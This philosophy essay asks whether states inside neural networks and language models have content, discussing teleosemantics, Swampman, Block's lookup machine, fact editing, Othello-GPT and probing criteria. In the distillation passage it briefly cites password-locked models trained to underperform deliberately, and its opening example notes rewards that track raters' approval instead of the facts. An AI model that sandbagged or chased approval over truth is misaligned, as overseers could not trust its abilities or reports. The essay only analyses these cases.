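This makes a rewarded output more probable, and a larger reward has a larger effect. Suppose the greenhouse system receives a reward of 1 if the roof was closed in rain or open in dry weather, and 0 otherwise. Success now means that the roof suits the weather. R contributes to this because it usually occurs when it is raining, so its Normal condition is rain. But suppose the rewards come from people who never look outside and judge the system by the weather report. Success then means getting their approval, and R only needs to correspond to the report.

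Reinforcement learning also fits Papineau's definition of representation in *Teleosemantics* better than pretraining does. He defines representations as having the biological function of guiding behaviour in ways appropriate to certain conditions. His example is the vervet monkey, which has different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, each designed to prompt a different response. During pretraining, a model does nothing that could be appropriate or inappropriate to the conditions around it.

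Pretraining looks more like imitation. Shea notes that a person may pick up a behaviour by seeing others do it, without any feedback. In that case, learning from feedback doesn't explain the behaviour's function, but the behaviour may have acquired one earlier, as it spread through the social group. A model does receive feedback during pretraining, but only on how closely it matches what others have written. If its words have further functions, these may come from the writers.

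In 2021 Patrick Butlin argued that predicting words is a task about relations between words, so it gives a model no function that involves the world. He has since modified his position. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière have some sympathy with his 2021 view of pretraining, but propose other sources of functions that involve the world. People may rate a model's answers for truth, and further training on these ratings then aligns its outputs with the facts. Worked examples in a prompt may set a standard of correctness for a task. A model may also infer the rules of a game such as tic-tac-toe from records of play.

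Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees about pretraining but doubts that fine-tuning makes the difference. He imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing, which would probably still predict the next token very well. This shows that success at prediction doesn't always require functions that involve the world, but it doesn't show that prediction never produces them. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that tracking the world could be a means to predicting text about it. A model that has to continue a physics textbook would do better with some grasp of physics. Parts often have one function as a means to another, as hearts keep animals alive by pumping blood.

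Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a marginal procedure, since GPT-3 was already impressive without it, and that it would be odd if so little extra training decided whether a model's states had content. This objection is less convincing, because on a history-based theory the kind of process matters more than how long it took, and Shea accepts that a single episode of learning can explain a behaviour. The objection also wouldn't apply to a model that owed much of its skill to reinforcement learning. A better reason for caution is that a little fine-tuning may leave most of a model's middle layers unchanged, and could give new functions only to those states whose results affected the feedback.

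### Giving content to the words instead

Grindrod mainly proposes asking whether a model's words have meaning, instead of looking for content inside the model. He applies Millikan's theory of language, according to which people keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it helps both speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences, for example, function to produce true beliefs in hearers by corresponding to states of affairs. A particular sentence can have this function even if nobody believes it, and its speaker need not have had any particular thought.

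On this view, a word from a language model is meaningful if its function helps to explain why the model reproduced it. The name "Nero", traced in the sand by an ant by chance, fails this test because the name's function had nothing to do with the ant's path. Grindrod also excludes a simple program that chooses each word from the previous one alone. He argues that a language model passes because pretraining makes it sensitive to the factors that led people to use each word where they did.

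The distinction between the simple program and the language model is hard to defend. The program would write "Rome" after "ancient" because people often wrote the two words together, and they did so because it helped them talk about Rome. So the word's function also helps explain the program's output, though less directly. Grindrod can reply that the program's analysis is too shallow, but that reply makes meaningful use a matter of degree.

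Grindrod reaches a similar result with Evans's account of names, which distinguishes "producers", people who deal directly with the thing named, from "consumers", people who only pass on and use information about it. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", and language models would be consumers of every name they use. Evans required that a speaker intend to take part in the practice of using a name, but Grindrod drops this requirement to avoid attributing intentions to models.

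Mandelkern and Linzen also argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) that words refer to things because of the right kind of natural history linking them, not because of the speaker's beliefs, experiences or capacities. If they are right, practical-ability accounts are the wrong theories for words, though they may still suit inner states. The greenhouse model's word "rain" could refer to rain even if R meant only that certain words were likely to follow. This is of limited help to interpretability researchers, who wanted to know about R.

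### Swampman

Swampman, from a 1987 thought experiment by Donald Davidson, is the human counterpart of the accidental frog. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. History-based theories imply that Swampman's states have no content, although he walks and talks like that person.

Millikan accepts this and argues that generalisations about humans could hold of Swampman only by accident, since species are historical kinds. Shea objects that Swampman would fall off a cliff exactly as a human would, so we still need to know why content should depend on descent when falling doesn't. Papineau replies that our everyday notion of content has turned out to track historical facts, but would have tracked something else if swamp creatures had been common. This reply is less reassuring for networks, because people can produce networks with unusual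 histories whenever they like.

Shea's own reply is that simple systems need some history before there is any success or failure for their contents to explain. He imagines a swamp system, Catcher, that reliably grabs moving objects, and another, Misser, that just as reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand. A chance event then alters Catcher so that it behaves like Misser. If content depended only on what a system now reliably does, the altered Catcher would be succeeding at something new, and we couldn't say that it was misjudging the object's path. The history can be short, since Catcher's states begin to have contents once catching things has shaped what it learns. Shea also allows that the conscious thoughts of a swamp human might have content from the start.

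Landau and Keren infer that lacking an evolutionary past need not prevent language models from having content. This seems right for trained models. But a swamp network would be less likely than Swampman to acquire functions. Its weights would normally stay fixed, and Shea counts contributions to survival only in organisms, so it might run for years without acquiring a function. The restriction to organisms may be too strict, however, since Shea's own toy example is a robot that acquires the function of reaching a power source partly because reaching it has kept the robot running. Some networks can also learn without changing their weights. In the paper on neural networks, Shea describes systems trained on many related tasks, whose activity comes to track which choices are likely to bring rewards.

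### Copies, twins and retrained networks

In *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, Rama (2024) argues that a teleosemantic theory must meet a historical requirement and also analyse the present properties that make a system's states about something. Five kinds of network illustrate the consequences of relying only on history or only on present abilities.

| Network | History-based accounts | Present-ability accounts |
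|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of trained weights | Same contents as the original | Same contents in the same surroundings |
| Random twin of a trained network | No contents at first | Same contents in the same surroundings |
| Transformer compiled by hand | Contents that derive from the designer's purposes | Contents that fit what it can do |
| Model distilled from another | Contents that depend on matching the other model | Contents that fit its own abilities |
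| Model fine-tuned for a new task | Old or new contents, depending on how much history counts | Contents that change as its abilities change |

Copying a file is a very clear case of reproduction. The copy has its weights because the original had them, and people usually copy a network because it works. History-based accounts can also explain why a damaged copy counts as malfunctioning. If an error turns the sorting machine's weight of 2 into −2, h1 keeps its old function, and the machine is sorting badly. On a present-ability account, the damaged machine is simply able to put light objects on the left. The theorist needs a further standard, such as the purpose of whoever runs the machine, to call this a failure.

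A random twin of a large network is practically impossible, since a billion weights of 16 bits each would require 16 billion bits to match by chance. But the sorting machine has only two weights, and if they are whole numbers from −2 to 2, a random choice gives the trained values, 2 and 0, one time in 25. Suppose we put the twin's file in a folder with the trained one and lose the labels. On a history-based account, h1 means "heavy" in the trained machine and nothing in its twin, but no test of the files could show which is which. We could treat the twin as if it had been trained, but *Teleosemantics & Swampman* points out that content would then no longer depend on the system's actual history. Present-ability accounts avoid this result, but they face Shea's problem of the altered Catcher. A history-based theorist can add that the twin acquires a function once somebody adopts it for sorting,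 since Shea counts adoption as a kind of history.

Programmers can also set the weights of a transformer directly, or use a compiler to turn an ordinary program into weights. Suppose a programmer intends such a network to count the opening brackets in a line of code, but a slip makes it ignore the first one. Shea counts deliberate design as a source of functions, and separately allows that a programmer may intend a state to have a certain content, as with an entry in a database. Either way, the counting state misrepresents the number of brackets. But its content then derives from the programmer's mind, which is why Shea leaves design out of the explanation of where content ultimately comes from. On a present-ability account, the state may accurately represent the number of opening brackets after the first, in which case the slip does not count as an error.

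In distillation, engineers train a small "student" network to match the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student's loss is lowest when it agrees with the teacher, even if the teacher is wrong. On a strict history-based reading, the student's states are therefore about what the teacher would output. The password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built make this reading look odd, because they were trained to imitate a weaker model, so a wrong answer often counted as a success. A theorist could instead say that the student inherits the functions of the teacher's outputs, as people inherit customs by imitation. But the student may have fewer layers and quite different internal states, so the inherited functions won't usually tell us what any one of those states means. Present-ability accounts can ignore where the student got its skills, but they still need a standard by which a mistake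 copied from the teacher counts as a mistake.

A history-based theorist must decide how far back to look when a network is fine-tuned for a new task. Suppose red objects must now go in the left bin, whatever they weigh. If shape and colour are independent in the new examples, the average squared error is a² + (b − 2)², and gradient descent in small steps moves the weights in a straight line from a = 2 and b = 0 to a = 0 and b = 2. At the end, h1 still registers shape but no longer affects the output. It has then lost its content on a present-ability account, but still means "heavy" if all of its history counts. Shea, who follows Peter Godfrey-Smith in giving priority to recent history, would presumably say that h1 loses its old function at some point. In larger networks, retraining may also destroy the old skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

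Halfway through the retraining, both weights are 1. The output is 2 for red squares, 0 for blue squares and red circles, and −2 for blue circles, so only red squares go left. The machine can now pick out red squares, which neither task required, and a present-ability theorist may have to assign contents that fit this ability. A history-based theorist can say that the machine is making mistakes. It misplaces blue squares by the old task's standard and red circles by the new one's. This theorist then has to say at which step of the retraining the standard changed.

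## When the same behaviour has different internal causes

Two networks can have different weights and still give the same output for every input. If a state's content depends only on what its possessor can do, two such networks seem unable to differ in content, however differently they work inside. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that makes this conclusion hard to accept.

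### A machine that talks from a table

Two people could type out only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. In Block's thought experiment, programmers go through them and keep those in which the second person's remarks all make sense. To make the replies convincing, they write what his Aunt Bertha might say. A machine stores the list. When someone types a first remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the second line. When the person answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on for an hour.

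The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster. If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We would think this player was a genius until we learned the method.

Block was attacking the view that intelligence is the capacity to converse sensibly, but his objection also applies to accounts that ground content in abilities. Suppose you tell the machine that your dog is ill. Its place in the list now enables it to recommend a vet, and to ask ten minutes later how old the dog is. If a state is about whatever it enables its possessor to deal with, the machine's place in the list is about your dog. Most of us would say instead that the machine has only found the next line in its list.

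Insisting on bodily skills, such as the turning and reaching that interested Evans, doesn't help. Block imagines eyes that pass on a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such pictures at a given resolution, so there are only finitely many series of a given length. Programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for each series, and a robot working from that list could reach for a cup as well as anyone.

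Nobody could build the machines Block describes. On his rough figures, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible. This seems right against the grounding claim that having a content just is having certain abilities, because that claim implies that nothing could have the abilities without the content. Someone who treats abilities only as evidence of content can accept that such a machine is possible, since evidence can mislead in far-fetched cases.

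An ability theorist might object that the machine can converse for only an hour, whereas a person with unlimited memory and patience could continue forever. Block accepts that there is probably some such difference. But describing it requires separating a person's language mechanisms from their memory and motivation, which means considering more than what the person can do.

An ability-based account would do better to admit that it matters how an ability comes about, but it shouldn't require human mechanisms. Block thinks that Martians with a very different psychology could be as intelligent as we are. He claims only that at least one kind of inner process rules out intelligence, and he says little about what the lookup table lacks beyond a certain "richness".

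### Abilities with a common cause

A debate about language produced a more precise condition. Michael Dummett wrote in 1976 that if a Martian or a robot behaved in the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different from ours. Gareth Evans gave mechanisms a larger role in his 1981 paper "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge", and Martin Davies developed the idea in 1987.

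Evans considers a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. The name "a" refers to John, and the predicate "F" means bald. One speaker has learned all hundred sentences separately. Another has a single state for each word and a way of combining them. Both understand the same sentences, but only the second has a state that explains why she understands all ten sentences containing "a". On this view, to have such a state is to know tacitly what "a" means. As Wright (1986) describes Evans's position, a satisfactory theory of what the words mean must reflect the causal structure of the physical states that underlie the speaker's dispositions.

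The two kinds of speaker differ in which sentences they learn and lose together. Suppose we teach a beginner the ten sentences containing "a" and the ten containing "F", nineteen in all, because "a is F" is in both groups. A beginner of the second kind will then understand the other 81 without being taught them, while one of the first kind will understand none of them. If the second speaker has a stroke and forgets what "a" means, she loses ten sentences at once, whereas the first speaker could lose any one of them and keep the rest.

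The pattern of sentences a speaker loses can mislead us about the internal cause. If the first speaker kept the phrases in a notebook in alphabetical order, one torn page could remove every sentence beginning with "a". Changing what a speaker has learned is more revealing. If we replace "John" with "Peter" in one notebook entry, the other nine stay the same. If we alter the second speaker's state for "a" so that she takes it to refer to Peter, she correctly reinterprets all ten sentences.

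Aunt Bertha's machine fails this test. If her cat is called Tom, the name occurs in an enormous number of stored conversations, and changing it in one leaves the others unchanged. Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a branching tree. Damage to a branch affects every conversation on it, but those conversations share an opening line rather than a subject. The test supports attributing a content only if the common cause matches some pattern in what the machine appears to know.

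We can also build a look-up version of the toy sorting machine. Replace h1 and h2 with four units that are each 1 for one type of object and 0 for the rest:

y = 2·g1 + 2·g2 − 2·g3 − 2·g4

Here g1 responds to red squares, g2 to blue squares, g3 to red circles and g4 to blue circles. This machine puts every object in the same bin as the original does. But if we set h1 to 0 in the original, squares of both colours go right, and if we set g1 to 0 in the new machine, only red squares do. Only the original has a single unit that explains how the machine handles squares.

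The example also shows a weakness in the test. With only one response to explain, we can always find a common cause if we look close enough to the output. In both machines, every square makes y equal to 2, so the responses to squares have a common cause at that point, even in the look-up version. If we count directions as vehicles, the direction that adds g1 and g2 and subtracts g3 and g4 also equals shape exactly. The test is more informative when one state explains several different responses, as a person's grasp of "a" explains how they understand different sentences.

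A theorist who adopts this condition can still hold that abilities determine what a state is about. The condition determines whether a single state underlies those abilities and can have that content. The theorist gives up the claim that abilities alone determine content, but this seems a reasonable concession because the condition excludes Aunt Bertha's machine.

### Editing facts in a language model

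In 1990 Davies argued that neural networks with distributed states, in which each item is a pattern over many units, cannot have tacit knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) argues that language models can. It illustrates Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge with a network that completes sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and sentences about the Brandenburg Gate with "Berlin". First, the network's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Second, one common cause must produce all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, and another must produce all the answers about the Brandenburg Gate. Third, the inputs about the tower must share some physical property that activates the right cause.

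Davies thought that networks fail the third condition because the pattern of activations for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns have no single property in common. Budding replies that the patterns only need to be close to each other, and that language models place words of similar meaning close together. This seems fair, since a mechanism can respond in the same way to slightly different patterns, as a lock does to slightly worn keys.

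Her evidence for the second condition comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They corrupted the model's activations until it could no longer complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and then restored them piece by piece to see which brought back the right answer. Activations in the small networks of the middle layers mattered a good deal. Meng and colleagues suggested that these networks work like an index, where the pattern for "Eiffel Tower" retrieves the tower's properties. They then calculated a change to the weights that would make the same pattern retrieve "Rome".

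After such an edit, the model usually gave the new location even when the question was worded differently, and its answers about other landmarks mostly stayed the same. In another example, researchers edited the model to place the tower in Berlin, and it wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that the answers have a common cause. If the model had stored each wording separately, the edit should have affected only one of them.

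Some rewordings kept the old answer, and some unrelated answers changed. More seriously, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the place where the first experiment had located the fact. Budding infers that this way of locating facts may not reliably find the common cause. The edit may also create a common cause instead of revealing one. Meng and colleagues chose the new weights so that the model would answer "Rome", and the edit could override whatever had produced "Paris", even if different wordings had produced it through different causes. The experiments do suggest that the model processes differently worded questions about the tower through a shared part of the network.

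Like Davies, Budding does not require the common cause itself to have a meaning. Even a perfect result would therefore leave open whether the state is about a tower in Paris or about which words tend to follow "Eiffel Tower". Tacit knowledge also falls short of belief because it usually serves only one purpose, such as helping a speaker form sentences, whereas we can use a belief for many.

### Othello-GPT

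In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A human player looks at the board to see which moves are legal. Li and colleagues, in work from 2022 and 2023, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in millions of games written only as lists of moves, such as A4, E6, B3. They gave it no rules and no information about the board.

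According to Yetman, 99.99 percent of the moves Othello-GPT produced were legal. Li and colleagues then retrained it without a quarter of the game tree, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On a test set that included such games, 99.98 percent of its moves were legal. Yetman argues that a look-up table can't explain this, because it can only return what someone has put into it. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

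This result clearly rules out a table of whole games, but it is weaker evidence against a table of smaller pieces. A game in the withheld quarter contains new positions, but any single line, such as two white discs between a black disc and an empty square, probably also occurs in games the model has seen. A system that had stored the right response to each short line might also produce legal moves in new positions. To decide between these explanations, we have to look inside the model.

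Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about roughly a fifth of the squares, but slightly more complex ones were wrong about fewer than 2 percent. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe's output for some square switched to a disc of the other colour. The model's predictions changed to match the legal moves on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that board.

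Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explained later in 2023 why the linear probes had failed. The model predicts moves for both players, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether the disc is black. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

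colour = m · t

A linear probe can only add up activations with fixed weights, so it can't compute this product, even if it can read m and t separately. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to find m instead, and the probes did very well. Pushing the model's activations along the direction for m was also enough to change its predictions.

This is good evidence by the test that Evans and Davies proposed. Whether a square holds one's own disc affects the legality of many moves, and changing a single state altered the predictions for those moves together. But the evidence concerns one square at a time, so it doesn't show that the model works out the board by applying the general rule that trapped discs change colour.

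The research post *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) reported evidence that the model had learned a large number of special cases, whereas a programmer would write one rule for all lines on the board. Many of the model's units seemed to follow rules that applied only to particular squares. For example, one rule might be that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the disc on B4 has changed colour.

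The Othello model may still have states about the board, even though it relies on many local rules. Those rules describe how the model produces its record of each square, and many later computations can still share that record. The rules do count against the stronger claim that the model has a single unified understanding of how Othello works. They also suggest that it may go wrong on rare sequences of moves that none of its rules cover.

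Tests from 2025 give mixed evidence about whether models learn a world model of Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello moves and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board, which they took as stronger support for a world model than earlier work had given. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues tested what a trained model carries over to a new task by fine-tuning models on small amounts of data to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The incorrect reconstructions often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board.

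The result from Vafa and colleagues bears more directly on content, because the original training rewarded a model for predicting the next move, and two different boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction. A model that treats such boards alike may have states that represent which moves are legal, and only roughly where the discs are. The interventions on single squares suggest a more detailed representation, but they used activations that researchers had selected because a probe could read the board from them. A model might keep a detailed record of the board for its usual task and still rely mainly on the legal moves when it learns a new one.

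### Rotating the colours

Yetman's other example comes from Patel and Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave a language model sixty colour codes with their names. Each code gave the amounts of red, green and blue, so orange was [255, 165, 0]. All sixty came from a limited part of the colour range. The researchers then asked the model to name colours from outside that part. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34 percent of the time.

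The model's training data from the internet might have included these pairs of colour codes and names. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the colours, giving each name the code of a different colour while keeping the distances and directions between colours the same. The model could hardly have memorised these false pairs, but it still scored 36 percent. When they shuffled the pairs at random, which destroyed the relations between colours, the score fell to 13 percent.

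This is a good test because memorised pairs should have made the rotated version harder. The model probably used some information about how colours are related, such as that orange lies between red and yellow. However, it could have learned this from how people use colour words, and Yetman deliberately leaves open whether the contents of a language model concern only text or also the world. The scores are also low, though the marking was strict, and "wine" counted as wrong if the expected name was "dark red".

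A defender of the look-up view can say that language models are look-up tables that allow approximate matches. In Yetman's example, a translation program has never been given the word "kitty" but returns the French for "kitten", because the two words share several pairs of letters. Yetman replies that a program that groups words by their letter pairs already represents those pairs, so the approximate-table view is a version of the representational view. The reply may be correct, but it makes the conclusion much less interesting, because generalisation can then show that a model has some representations without showing that it has any about kittens.

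Yetman also accepts that no behaviour proves that a system has representations. A driver who has never gone from work to her children's school may get there by using a map, by trying every road, or by always turning right in a town where that happens to lead to the school. Generalisation makes the look-up explanation more complicated and therefore less likely, but researchers still have to examine the model to find out what produces the behaviour.

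### Too many cases to store

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that nothing that behaves intelligently in the real world could rely on a complete table. His example is a grey photograph of his cat in a hat, which has 1,434 by 1,076 pixels. Each pixel can have any of 256 shades, so the number of possible pictures of that size is

256^1,542,984

A lookup table would need an entry for every possible input. A fruit fly has about 5,600 light receptors, and if each could only be on or off, there would be 2⁵⁶⁰⁰ possible patterns. That is more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰, which exceeds Block's estimate for an hour of conversation. Yet image classifiers with tens of millions of weights can recognise objects in pictures they have never seen. Poldrack concludes that they must exploit the structure of the world, such as the fact that a cat is the same cat three pixels further down. He therefore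 holds that any intelligent organism needs internal states that correspond systematically to that structure, though he allows that some habits may work without them.

The argument against complete tables is convincing as a claim about real systems, but it doesn't remove the philosophical problem, because Block needed only a possible machine. He also considered adding to the definition of intelligence that a system must avoid this explosion of cases, and replied that this already places a condition on its inner workings. An ability theorist who appeals to Poldrack also concedes that inner workings matter.

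Avoiding the explosion may not be enough either. Block imagines a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It needs no table, since it solves the same equations over and over, but he still thinks it isn't intelligent. The computer would meet the common-cause condition, however, because its simulation would include a brain with a pattern that explained all its answers about your dog, and changing that pattern would change those answers together. A theorist who accepts the condition should probably say that this pattern is about your dog.

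A network's structure can also suit the world without any of its states representing the world, just as a fish's shape suits the water without representing it. Many image classifiers apply the same small filter at every position in a picture, so they respond in much the same way wherever a cat appears. This makes them good at recognising cats in new positions, but no activation in them has to represent the fact that objects stay the same when they move.

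Poldrack has better evidence for contentful states in an experiment on mice by Marshel and colleagues (2019). They used light to activate particular neurons in the visual cortex, and the mice behaved as if they had seen something that wasn't there. The state guided the mice's behaviour in the usual way even without its usual cause. This is a reason to think the neurons' activity itself mattered to the mice, beyond any general fit between their brains and their surroundings.

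## Testing whether a network uses a state to represent something

Many things affect a system's behaviour without representing anything, such as the oxygen supply to a mouse's brain. So an internal state doesn't necessarily represent something just because changing it changes the behaviour. To test whether a state represents some property, an experimenter has to change what the state indicates about that property, leave everything else alone, and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. Harding turned this idea into definitions for language models, in which probes measure both what a state indicates and how an intervention has changed it.

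### Harding's three criteria

On Harding's account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding draws the criteria from views widely held among philosophers of cognitive science and offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions.

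We can test whether a network's activations carry information about something by training a probe to predict it from them. Suppose a probe classifies words as nouns or verbs, and the two are equally common, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with. We can measure the probe's loss on a word as −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. If its average loss on new words is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about part of speech. They may carry more, since a better probe might have a lower loss.

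Use is harder to test, because nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the activations. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. A plausible stand-in must be accurate, and it must read the activations in a way that the later layers could. For example, if those layers are linear, the probe should be linear too. Researchers also try to exclude probes that could succeed by memorising, by checking whether the same kind of probe can learn randomly assigned labels.

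The experimenter then looks for an intervention *a* on the activations *h* that makes every plausible probe *g* for the property less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Here H is the entropy of the probe's answer. If a probe gives "waltzes" an 80 percent probability of being a verb, the entropy is about 0.72 bits. An intervention that lowers that probability to 50 percent raises the entropy to 1 bit. The intervention must also leave the answers of probes for other properties almost unchanged, which Harding calls the control condition. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information.

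Without the control condition, the test could easily mislead. Suppose BERT has to choose between "waves" and "wave" in a sentence about a man with some children. An experimenter blurs the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT no longer gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". BERT may have been using the number of the nouns, but the intervention may also have scrambled the information about which noun goes with the verb, and that alone could explain the result.

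To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter changes the activations so that the probes' answers move closer to the truth, again without disturbing other properties. If the output improves, the activations misrepresented the property. In the case of John's waltzes, the intervention would make the probes more confident that "waltzes" is a noun. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the proposed explanation of its error has passed the test. Otherwise, the error had some other cause.

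In the toy sorting machine, setting h1 to 0 raises the squared error on every training object from 0 to 4, so h1 passes the test for use, but h2 fails it, as the earlier flips suggested it would. A probe for weight trained on the original objects will classify the hollow, light square as heavy. Changing h1 from +1 to −1 corrects this and reduces the error on the square from 16 to 0, which suggests that h1 misrepresented its weight.

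However, the same change makes a probe for shape give wrong answers, so it violates the control condition. We can't alter what h1 indicates about weight without altering what it indicates about shape. Harding accepts that in some such cases it is indeterminate which of the two properties the activations represent. The result also depends on the task, since the same change would make the output worse if the task were to sort by shape.

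No experimenter can try every plausible probe or control for every other property, so real experiments only approximate these definitions. Harding suggests training several probes, controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations, and comparing the results with those of random interventions of the same size. Even then, later layers may compensate for the damage or respond strangely to activations unlike any they normally receive. Harding therefore treats representing a property as a matter of degree.

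### Removing a property from the activations

Researchers were intervening on activations before Harding proposed these definitions. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear probe for some property, remove from the activations the directions it uses, and repeat the process with a new probe on what remains until linear probes can no longer detect the property.

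In the same year, Elazar and colleagues used this method for what they called amnesic probing. They removed information about a linguistic property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations and looked at the effect on its predictions of missing words. An ordinary probe could have shown only that the information was there. To check that the effect didn't come simply from removing directions, they also removed the same number of random directions.

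One of Harding's two objections to treating the method as a test of use is that it removes only what a linear probe can find. Ravfogel and colleagues themselves showed that a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards. If BERT's later layers also recover the property non-linearly, BERT may perform as well as before even though it uses the property.

The other objection is that the method may remove too much. We might expect this when two properties are correlated, but Harding's point is different. Two correlated properties may have separate vehicles, and two uncorrelated ones may share a vehicle. Suppose z is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, y is +1 for singular words and −1 for plural ones, and all four combinations are equally common. Two units then carry both properties as follows:

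u1 = z

u2 = y − z

A probe can read part of speech from u1, and number from u1 + u2. The first round of the method sets u1 to 0. But u2 is 0 or −2 for nouns and 0 or 2 for verbs, so a second probe can still partly recover part of speech, and the method removes u2 as well. Nothing is left, so the information about number is also lost, even though number and part of speech were independent.

If the model now chooses the wrong verb forms, we can't tell which of the two losses is responsible, even by comparing the result with random projections. A gentler intervention would set u1 to 0 and replace u2 with u1 + u2. This would remove part of speech and leave number as easy to read as before. Harding still thinks that iterative nullspace projection can give coarse evidence of use and help researchers find the region of activations where finer interventions are worth trying.

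### What a system is able to exploit

Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state R of a system to represent something, and leaves open whether they are also necessary:

- Information: R carries information about it.
- Exploitability: the system can exploit that information.
- Behaviour: exploiting the information enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the thing represented.
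- Role: R plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Behaviour is robust if it would persist despite small changes in circumstances. "Enables" is deliberately used in a weak sense, since a map enables someone to find their way only if they also have a sensible method of reading it.

The exploitability condition concerns what the system is able to do. In Yetman's example, the information in a map of Toronto is exploitable by someone who can navigate with the map, but not by someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk. Yetman invites readers to interpret "can exploit" according to whatever theory of ability they prefer, which leaves a lot open. With its present weights, the sorting machine can't respond to the information about colour in h2, but it could after a little retraining, so whether that information is exploitable depends on whether we hold the weights fixed.

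Yetman proposes testing exploitability with small, simple probes, on the grounds that if a tiny probe can extract some information, a much larger network can too. But the probe had to learn how to extract it, so its success suggests only that a large network could learn to do the same. The conditions on behaviour and role help to show that this network already can, because they require it to actually exploit the information.

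A successful probe may also have picked up something other than the property its designers intended. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activations of a LLaMA language model to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probes did well on statements like those in their training set but much worse on negated versions, in some cases worse than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found something that merely correlated with truth in the training examples. Yetman replies that the activations still carried information about truth, if only indirectly, much as neurons early in the visual system carry information about objects by responding to patterns on the retina. This is enough to meet the information condition within the original set of statements, but it gives little reason to say that the activations represent truth, since the correlation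 did not hold for negated statements.

Yetman also disagrees with Harding about whether representation is relative to a task. On Harding's criteria, activations represent a property in the context of a particular task. Yetman objects that if I have a map of Toronto, it should help to explain how I get from any place in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. This seems right about what makes representations worth mentioning in explanations. But Yetman also says that how robust a behaviour is depends on the task and the environment. A crude rule may work on one set of sentences and fail on another, so the behaviour condition may hold for one set and not the other. Harding could also define a broad task that covers trips all over the city. They would then mostly disagree over whether to mention the task in the definition or when applying it.

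### A map held upside down

The more important disagreement is about error. A driver might always line up north on the map with south on the compass. If the destination is three kilometres north and one east, the driver goes three south and one west, and ends up six kilometres south and two west of it. The failure is so systematic that we could use the map to predict where the driver will end up. Yetman argues that this driver has a map of Toronto just as much as a driver who reads it properly, so an accurate representation can lead to reliable failure. A mostly inaccurate one can also lead to reliable success, as when a map shows only the highways correctly and the driver never leaves them. Yetman concludes that accuracy doesn't explain success by itself, and leaves misrepresentation out of the conditions.

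This conclusion doesn't really follow. Harding's criterion requires only that the state could misrepresent something, and a map of Toronto could be wrong whether or not anyone reads it properly. But the example is a problem for Harding's test, in which a state misrepresents a property if correcting the state improves the output. Suppose a printer has swapped north and south on the map, and the confused driver holds it upside down and arrives safely. Correcting the map would get the driver lost, so by this test the map wasn't misrepresenting the city. Harding trains probes to match the truth, so they are good stand-ins for a reader who holds the map the right way up, but not for this driver.

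A consumer theorist can answer Yetman that past drivers reached their destinations because places near the top of such maps were in the north and the drivers held the maps accordingly. The map therefore still represents those places as being in the north when a driver holds it upside down, and that driver is misusing an accurate map. Yetman's objection applies to theories on which a representation's content depends on its present user's success, but in consumer semantics it depends on the successes that explain why the map and its readers work as they do. If a whole community had always held maps upside down, and printers had put south at the top to suit them, those maps would represent places near the top as being in the south.

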